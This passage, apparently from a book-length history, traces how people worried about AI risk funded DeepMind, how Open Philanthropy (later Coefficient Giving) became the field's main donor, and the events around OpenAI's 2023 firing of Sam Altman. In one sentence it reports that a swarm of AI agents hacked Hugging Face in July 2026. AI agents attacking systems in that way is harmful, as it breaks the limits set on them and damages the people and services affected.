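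He explained his reasoning in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023): "I want to displace money that doesn't care." The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?* adds that he wanted a say in companies that might take too much risk.

Displacement works only if the company could have raised the money anyway. Suppose a start-up wants $10 million and investors with no interest in safety are offering all of it. If Tallinn invests $1 million, his money replaces $1 million of theirs. The company raises the same amount but gains a shareholder who asks about safety. But if the other investors are offering only $9 million, his money displaces nobody and helps the company build AI faster.

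DeepMind looks closer to the second case. It had trouble raising money in London, and Hassabis was spending half his time looking for it in California. Tallinn could still defend the investment by arguing that influence over the company was worth some acceleration. That argument depends on what he could do with the influence, and Google's purchase of the company soon ended his say as a shareholder.

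Tallinn raised the danger of an AI race in his 2011 emails to Karnofsky, asking whether several groups with competing systems would come under "enormous strategic pressure" to make theirs the most powerful. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but thought it more likely that the first group to switch on such a system would win outright. By 2023 several companies were racing each other, some of them with Tallinn's money, and Semafor reported that he thought his attempt to steer them had failed.

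He has since gone beyond seeking a voice in the companies and called for limits on AI development. According to doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*, he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

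Tallinn also funded people who study the risk. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and he sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* puts his lifetime giving to AI safety above $150 million, with his main channel, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, distributing $34.33 million in 2025. These figures are a compiler's estimates and show scale rather than exact amounts. His reputation also helped. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre with him, wrote that he had heard the arguments about existential risk many times but began to take them seriously when he saw that someone known for practical work in software did so.

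### What the founders asked of Google

Hassabis decided to sell DeepMind because salaries in AI were rising and he hated fundraising. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake in the company, boasted about it to Google co-founder Larry Page, and a bidding war followed that only Google could win. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports Mallaby's view that Hassabis was not always attached to the deal.

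Hassabis didn't fully trust Google with what might become the most powerful technology in history, so he bargained for autonomy as well as money, and for an oversight committee to ensure that anyone using DeepMind's AI did so safely and ethically. He invited Musk to join the committee. Mallaby describes a tense meeting at Musk's company SpaceX. In 2015, Musk helped start OpenAI as a rival.

The committee no longer exists, and Google has absorbed DeepMind completely. *Book Review* adds that the company now sells military technology to the government, and calls the plan a complete failure. That seems right about the committee, because once Google owned DeepMind, the founders could protect their independence only as long as Google was willing to honour the arrangement.

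Legg's own work on safety lasted longer. By 2023 he was leading a team on the technical safety of AGI, and for years he had used job interviews to see how applicants reacted to its risks. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Legg had also started an internal AGI discussion group, which had around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff.

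It is less clear how much this changed the company's products. Legg told TIME that DeepMind was using nothing special to make Gemini, its main AI model, behave as intended, and that other companies used much the same methods. He expected to need "more interesting" techniques one or two generations later. Google had reached the third generation of Gemini by early 2026, so by his estimate DeepMind should now need those techniques.

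### Where Legg and Hassabis stand now

Both men signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and both expect AGI soon. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

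In public, Legg treats AI safety mainly as a technical problem that researchers can solve. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance that he and others would know by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend, and he criticised pessimists for ignoring the progress so far. Hassabis talks more about competition. At a June event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and asked for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up.

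That warning is a little awkward coming from Hassabis. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of him is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. The Millicosm reviewer makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Hassabis never acted as if superhuman AI were near and spread his researchers over weather forecasting, video and theorem-proving instead. Perhaps he wanted to win but expected a longer race, but either way his views on risk don't explain most of what the company did.

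### Ties to a movement that barely existed

DeepMind's strongest early ties were personal connections to people around the Singularity Institute. Legg knew Yudkowsky, who knew Thiel. Effective altruism had little to do with these ties. When Legg and his two co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, Giving What We Can was in its first year and had a few dozen members, and the vote that produced the name "effective altruism" was more than a year away.

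Two of DeepMind's investors, Thiel and Tallinn, had also supported the institute, which links the company to the same circle. Tallinn's stated reasons for investing concern safety. Thiel's motives are less clear, because a venture investor also expects a profit and the pitch that persuaded him was about chess.

Both investors later took part in effective altruism. They spoke at the EA Summit in 2013, and Tallinn spoke at EA Global in 2018. Their later involvement doesn't make their earlier investments effective altruist ones, and it is even weaker evidence about the founders, who attended a Singularity Summit to raise money. Neither Legg nor Hassabis adopted the effective altruist label. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), a published conversation, James Manyika introduces Hassabis as someone who fundamentally "thinks of himself as a scientist".

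The *shared belief* is narrow. Legg and Hassabis agree with many effective altruists that AI could cause human extinction, but Legg's forecast came from Kurzweil's book, and neither man's concern depended on a theory about the best use of charitable donations.

A critic could fairly say that people who feared superhuman AI helped launch one of the first companies that tried to build it, but it would be much harder to show that they ran the company. Yudkowsky made an introduction, and Tallinn held about 1% of the shares. Even Hassabis, who led DeepMind, could not preserve the oversight committee after he sold the company.

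## Open Philanthropy: from critic of AI-risk work to its main funder

Most independent groups that study AI risk depend on donations, unlike DeepMind, which could sell shares to Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. For about a decade, their largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who built its AI programme, had earlier spent years explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors.

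He always took the subject seriously. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the topic off. But he didn't think giving to the institute would do much good. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and encouraged interested readers to go too. Nick Beckstead, who later became his housemate and colleague, commented on the post.

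### The case against the Singularity Institute

By 2012 GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs to consider causes that lacked the measured results it usually required, so it could no longer say that AI was outside its scope. Karnofsky explained why he still refused in a LessWrong post that May.

Karnofsky imagined the best case for the institute's plan to build a "Friendly" AI, one with goals that people could live with. In this scenario, a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people have checked the designers' argument that the AI is safe. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the designers then switched it on. A proof can be valid and still rest on a bad definition of safety, or the AI can have harmless goals but a false picture of the world. Cryptographers still make mistakes of this kind after decades of proving their systems secure, and the institute would get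 only one try.

He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows you the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called software like this a *tool*. An *agent* does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a very capable AI that only makes suggestions, and use it to study how to make an agent safe. The institute seemed to assume that any powerful AI would be an agent, but Karnofsky found almost no argument for this in its publications.

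His remaining objection was that the future would probably look nothing like the institute's scenario. He gave more than a 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. He expected the institute's work to have no effect, but thought that any effect it did have would make extinction more likely.

The comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* include some good replies about tools and agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the mathematics of a safe tool isn't much easier to get right than that of a safe agent, although he allowed that there might be some difference in risk. A system administrator described how tools become agents in ordinary office work, where you write a program to answer a question and, once it answers reliably, let it act without your approval.

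The administrator's prediction has held up better than Karnofsky's. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theories. He was too pessimistic about the theories, since safety researchers still use several of the institute's concepts, including "alignment", as Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on the field's history and funding.

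### An organisation he would not bet on

The second half of the post was about the institute itself. It had few impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had watched both speak at the Summits and suspected they disagreed with the institute's main claims. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, without the achievements to support this. The 2009 theft had cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

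Supporters often told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Like Yudkowsky, he rejected this as Pascal's Mugging. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money into a fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for better organisations to appear, and a few years later he was in effect running such a fund.

The institute took the criticism well. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had failed to answer clearly. In the comments, he wrote that he had phoned the institute's advisers when he took the job, and most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't had the ability to run the organisation.

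### What changed between 2012 and 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's long account of his change of mind, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He devoted surprisingly little of it to new arguments for the danger. His main reason for doubt had been that hardly any computer scientists endorsed the institute's views. He had assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give, and his best guess was that these had something to do with tools and agents.

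Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues were either uninterested in the institute's questions or worried about looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found it close to what the institute had been saying for years. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it won a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that making AI share human values was a real problem. The book's critics didn't persuade Karnofsky, and none of them used his argument about tools.

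Reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question, so there were no experts with a good rebuttal they hadn't shared.

Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's argument. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an agent easier to build than a tool. His idea of a safe tool also depended on people being able to inspect its reasoning, but deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, made it hard to see how a system reached its answers.

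It was reasonable for Karnofsky to change his mind, because his prediction about how experts would react had failed. But the experts' lack of a rebuttal is weaker evidence than their agreement would be, and he acknowledged that he might have been wrong to change his view.

### The people who had introduced him to the subject

Karnofsky had first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people such as Michael Vassar, later the institute's president, and Carl Shulman. He calls them "pre-effective-altruists", because the movement had no name yet and he didn't think of altruism as their main interest. He enjoyed their company and their blogs, but thought they were hard to work with, bad at running organisations and too ready to draw enormous conclusions from short arguments. He tried their arguments on friends, who usually found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute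 explicitly".

He worried that liking them was a weakness. They talked the way he did but had accomplished little, so he tried to become more like successful people who talked differently. He later decided this was a mistake, because successful people were often too busy to think about unusual problems, while Shulman turned out to have read widely and critically. He also found that key staff at MIRI, as the institute was by then called, did not base their argument on a tiny chance of disaster, and that MIRI had become better run.

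Personal relations played some part. By 2016 Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, who had moved from Bostrom's institute in Oxford to Open Philanthropy and knew the community much better than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. He is not the best judge of that, but he volunteered the information, and outsiders can check several of his other reasons, such as the reception of Bostrom's book.

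Karnofsky publicly accepted the effective altruist label in 2016. "I identify as part of this community," he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), although he objected to some of its ideas, people and organisations. He explained that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding both AI safety and effective altruist organisations, and that this was a major reason why Open Philanthropy took them on. He has since moved to Anthropic.

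### Where the money comes from and who gets it

Open Philanthropy's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and their foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff investigate and recommend the grants.

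The staff compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how much money it already attracts, and how much more money would help. They then look for the best grants within each cause. For lead poisoning, they can measure the lead in children's blood. Nobody can measure a fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe, so for AI risk they rank proposals against each other and rely on judgement and intermediate goals, as Coefficient Giving (2025) explains.

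Some AI grants start with an application, often in reply to a public call for proposals. Others renew or expand earlier grants. Staff also look for gaps in the field and help create organisations to fill them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post on the EA Forum, describes a shortage of people to do this work. According to the post, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars go unspent for another year.

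A lot of the money goes on *field-building*, training and employing the people who will do the work. The funder's favourite example is MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. In 2019, when MATS was a student side project, Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000. Its first group had five fellows. It now runs several groups a year, each of around 100 people, admits 4 to 7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. These figures come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which the chief executive, Alexander Berger, also discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

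In 2025, the funder's field-building grants also supported training programs, research groups and a think tank. ERA received about $2.3 million for two research fellowships and a conference, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*. The same site lists about $1 million for ARENA, a course that teaches engineers technical safety skills, and $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a research group, to expand its technical team and start a governance team. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11.5 million over two years. A young engineer could take the course, win a fellowship and then find a job at one of these groups, with the same funder supporting each step.

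Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about the institute's research, then $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. The 2020 grant was more than fourteen times the institute's 2009 budget.

### How much of the field depends on one funder

The published totals cover different kinds of work, so they don't form a neat series.

| Period | AI safety giving | What the figure covers |
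|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | $330 million | All AI-risk grants so far, as counted by Campos and Schiff |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical AI safety only |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety only |

The larger 2024 figure comes from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which also reports substantially more giving since 2024. The other 2024 and 2025 figures come from Berger's letter, which attributes the jump in technical grants to a public call for proposals. The 2025 sum funded more than 200 grants.

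By a rough estimate, the funder may have given 68% of all AI safety donations in 2025. If technical safety accounted for $46 million of the $168 million in 2024, the other $122 million went to security and field-building. If spending on those two areas stayed the same in 2025, the funder gave about $279 million that year. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $34 million, all of which this estimate counts as AI safety. If all other donors gave $100 million, the total was $413 million.

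The $100 million from other donors is a guess. With $50 million, the funder's share would be 77%, and with $200 million it would be 54%. Even if the funder spent nothing on security and field-building in 2025, its technical grants alone would be 54% of the total with $100 million from other donors. So the funder probably supplied more than half of the donated money, though the estimate leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves.

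AI safety is still a minority of Coefficient Giving's work. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, less than a sixth of it to technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it recently committed $1 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends. That is about three times what it had given to AI safety by 2023. Smith reports that the organisation has given $7 billion altogether and expects to give $2 billion in 2026.

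Ordinary effective altruists moved towards AI as well. Global poverty was the top cause in the 2014 EA Survey. By 2019, respondents who had to choose one broad area picked the long-term future more often than poverty, although poverty still came first when the survey listed AI and the other long-term risks separately. The survey can't show whether the funder's money drew people towards AI or whether the same arguments persuaded both the community and the funder. Karnofsky's change of mind suggests that the community influenced the funder first.

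### Does one donor decide what the field believes?

Campos and Schiff think the effect of this money is hard to exaggerate. They argue that it let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels at once. In their history, the field began with MIRI's view that making AI safe was extremely difficult and that AI would advance in a sudden leap. From 2015, Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano promoted a more hopeful view, which gained influence as the grants grew. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought researchers could learn from experiments on real systems.

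The money can't have been the only cause, because experiments on AI also became more useful once there were capable systems to experiment on. The grants didn't produce agreement either. Some people in the field want AI companies to pause, while others work for those companies, and Campos and Schiff describe them arguing over whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. They also argue about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

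A funder can still narrow a field without anybody changing their mind. If an organisation with most of the money favours one approach, researchers who share its view find jobs more easily, and the rest may leave for other work. Nobody has published evidence that would measure this effect, such as a comparison of similar proposals that the funder accepted and rejected.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field produces its shared beliefs by looking at four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community with its own values and methods, whose social life and research support each other. In their opening example, a student joins a university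 group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

Much of that would also apply to young economists, who have their own seminars, mentors and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe AI safety in depth and chose not to examine neighbouring groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in the same way. Their study is therefore good evidence that the field has a distinctive culture, but it can't show that this culture is more closed than others, or that a particular donor made it so.

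A better test is whether outsiders check the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. The sample is tiny, one person did all the coding, and the study did not compare these papers with other AI research. But if a larger study finds the same thing, it would be a serious problem for a field in which one funder pays for so much of the work.

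In his letter, Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats the groups it supports almost like subcontractors. He describes the AI grants as bets across many possible futures, with no single theory of how to make AI go well. He was himself sceptical for years that AI deserved so much attention, so the organisation has at least promoted someone who doubted its priorities. He also writes that Coefficient Giving wants to create more organisations itself, which will make the trap harder to avoid.

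### Does the movement fund itself?

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that effective altruists ranked AI safety highly, which drew some of them into AI companies. ("Moloch" is rationalist slang for a bad outcome that nobody intended.) Some of those companies became enormously valuable and made their staff rich, and the staff now give to effective altruist organisations, including ones that evaluate the same companies. The essay says the movement is good at asking whether a charity is cost-effective but may struggle to ask whether its donors' interests have shaped its idea of cost-effectiveness.

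Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, written from outside the movement, predicts that much of the new AI wealth will pass through a few advisers close to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving has partly addressed this concern. In October 2026 it announced that any shares it receives from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies will go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. Its staff will therefore have no reason to favour such a company in the hope that its shares will fund their next grants. Berger also told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

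The new rule doesn't cover the donors. Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives $5 million of her shares to a fund, and the fund pays a research group to test that company's models. The group needs the engineer and her colleagues to stay rich and generous, and they will be richer if the tests go well. This conflict of interest matters even if everyone behaves honestly. Public money and donors with no stake in AI would help, but Berger thinks philanthropy has to build the expertise before governments are ready to use it.

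### Moskovitz, the movement and the new name

Moskovitz has supported effective altruism for longer than almost any other large donor, but he has also criticised it in public. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, he wrote on Twitter that effective altruism had either encouraged the unethical behaviour of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that either was bad.

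In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding some kinds of work, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and the possible moral status of AI systems. Moskovitz explained on the EA Forum that his attention and reputation were limited as well as his money, that unusual causes drew on all three, and that explaining each decision gave people more to attack. He continued to fund AI safety, one of the movement's main concerns.

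Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its announcement, it said it wanted to work with many more donors, who could now pay into separate funds for causes such as AI or farm animals. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds that it wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. A coefficient multiplies the quantity next to it, and the organisation sees itself as multiplying the effect of other people's money.

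These reasons fit what Open Philanthropy was already doing. It directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of the outside money had gone to global health.

Distance from effective altruism may have been another reason. The announcement never mentions the movement, which is a little odd given how much of it the organisation had funded. Berger told Smith in September 2026 that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage" and had taken many reputational hits. An organisation seeking new donors would have an obvious reason to keep quiet about the movement, and Moskovitz had already shown that he was thinking about his reputation.

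But the old name didn't contain the words "effective altruism", so changing it didn't remove any reference to the movement. Gertler (2025) announced the change on the EA Forum the same day, in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*. The organisation also planned to nearly triple the money available in 2026 for its fund for effective giving and careers, which suggests it wasn't leaving the movement. In the same interview Berger said that using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible was "pretty core" to its work, and that it funds a lot of the movement's infrastructure.

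The wish for more donors is enough to explain the new name. Avoiding the effective altruism label may have been a welcome side effect, but no one involved has given it as a reason. Berger's position in 2026 is more distant from the movement than Karnofsky's was ten years earlier, when Karnofsky wrote that he identified as part of the community. Yet the organisation now gives the movement far more money than it did then.

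## OpenAI: a grant, a board seat and the firing of Sam Altman

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a small non-profit in San Francisco that was trying to build advanced AI. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky. In November 2023 the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of his allies blamed effective altruists. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but two of the four directors who voted against Altman had ties to the movement.

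### How the founders came to fear AI

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* impressed OpenAI's founders as well as effective altruists. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it on his blog in February 2015 and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk also went to the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that helped change Karnofsky's mind. The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, organised it, and Musk then gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research.

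Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI that December. According to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, they argued that AI might be the most powerful and dangerous invention in history, and that the existential risk might call for an unusual corporate structure. They set up a non-profit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the organisation's success.

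Musk later fell out with the others and sued them in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the mission he had funded. The case has made a great deal of sworn testimony public. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he told jurors at the 2026 trial that he had wanted a non-profit because he worried about safety and didn't want companies like Google to be the only ones controlling AI. Altman remembered more excitement than fear. In a deposition quoted in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, he called himself "a sci-fi nerd" who thought AI would be one of the coolest things humanity could build. Brockman once told colleagues, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

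The founders therefore shared a belief with many effective altruists but planned to act on it differently. At its launch, OpenAI wanted to distribute AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous, since some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI later said it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI.

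### What the $30 million bought

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, for which the funder would receive no shares. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

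OpenAI had approached the funder about money for safety research, and the funder replied with this larger proposal. It cared more about the partnership than about what the money would pay for. Its staff thought that the leading AI research groups would shape how the technology turned out, and that only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly among them. They reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on risk. The forecast was good, but that doesn't mean a board seat was a good way to act on it.

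Open Philanthropy also disclosed, in its announcement of the grant, personal relationships that posed a conflict of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Disclosing the conflict of interest did not remove it. The funder based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading groups "in large part" on the opinions of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. The advisers may well have been right, and the funder also consulted other AI companies and safety organisations. But an outsider can't tell how much of the case for the grant came from people who worked at OpenAI and lived with someone from the funder.

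Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Because OpenAI had other rich backers, Hoffman suspected that it wanted the funder's endorsement more than its money. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, recalls that Altman was relaxed about the funder's involvement, happy for it to join in but with no hard feelings if it declined. This fits Hoffman's suspicion fairly well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Altman liked the people and welcomed their help.

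The same commenter points out that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. Karnofsky was on the board in 2019 when OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was less than 0.25% of that $13 billion. The grant soon stopped mattering financially, so any influence that came with it must have depended on Karnofsky's arguments.

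Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei and other colleagues had quit OpenAI to found Anthropic.

### Six directors

By the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for the company. The independent directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

Toner had the closest ties to effective altruism. She got to know the movement as a student in Melbourne, and then worked for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. She joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left, and by 2023 she was at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded heavily. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in November 2018, was a trustee of the Effective Ventures Foundation in Britain, the parent charity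 of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

D'Angelo had no comparable role. His closest link was a seat on the board of Asana, the software company co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's main donor. This business tie is little evidence of D'Angelo's own beliefs.

Three directors left during 2023, which shrank the board and gave Sutskever a chance to propose Altman's removal. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 that he had considered doing so for at least a year. He was waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

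### From the memo to the return

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner testified the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

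On Friday 17 November the four directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*), but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled that she put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think the situation was that extreme.

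That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

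Meanwhile, Altman was negotiating his return. Fortune (2026) reports from the trial that he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and that she replied, "Sam this is very bad". The board replaced Murati as interim chief with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

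Altman returned as chief executive four days after the board removed him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

The letter shows how strongly the staff wanted Altman back, but it is poor evidence of why the directors fired him, because most signatories knew little more than the public did. They also had a lot of money at stake. During the crisis, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's, an average of more than $30 million per employee, or $29 billion with his included.

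### What the law firm found

The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a roughly one-page summary of the review.

WilmerHale found that the old board's statement had accurately given its reasons, and that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and gave him no chance to respond. The firm concluded that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not mandate it. Good Morning America reported this as a finding that the removal wasn't warranted, which goes further than the summary does, because a dismissal can be warranted without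 being mandatory.

OpenAI did not release the full report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The journalist Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor, one of the two directors who oversaw it, could be impartial about Altman. These are good reasons to be careful with the summary. But a committee that leaned towards Altman would have had little motive to clear the old directors of running an ideological campaign against him, and Taylor told reporters that they had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

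### Was it an effective altruist coup?

Chris Lehane, who advised Altman during the crisis, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated a coup. That is true only if the movement's beliefs or loyalties drove the decision to fire Altman. Two of the people who made the decision had friends and former employers in the movement, but those ties alone don't make the claim true.

The evidence for the claim goes beyond the two directors' biographies. The board had spent months before the firing arguing over whom to add, and Heath names Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks as four AI safety experts it considered. Christiano had been Karnofsky's adviser and housemate. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which also gave Steinhardt's laboratory about $2.6 million for computing power and funded the centre that Hendrycks runs. Altman generally proposed people from commercial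 start-ups instead, and Toner agreed under oath that he had been dragging his feet. To Altman, the board's candidates could easily have looked like an attempt by one funder's network to take another seat.

It could also look like a board trying to hire an expert in a small field. Open Philanthropy funded so much AI safety work that almost any well-known researcher would have had some link to it.

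Safety came up repeatedly in the former directors' evidence. In her deposition, McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to the firing. Five concerned what Altman told people or failed to tell them, and at least four concerned safety.

| Incident | About AI safety? | About candour? |
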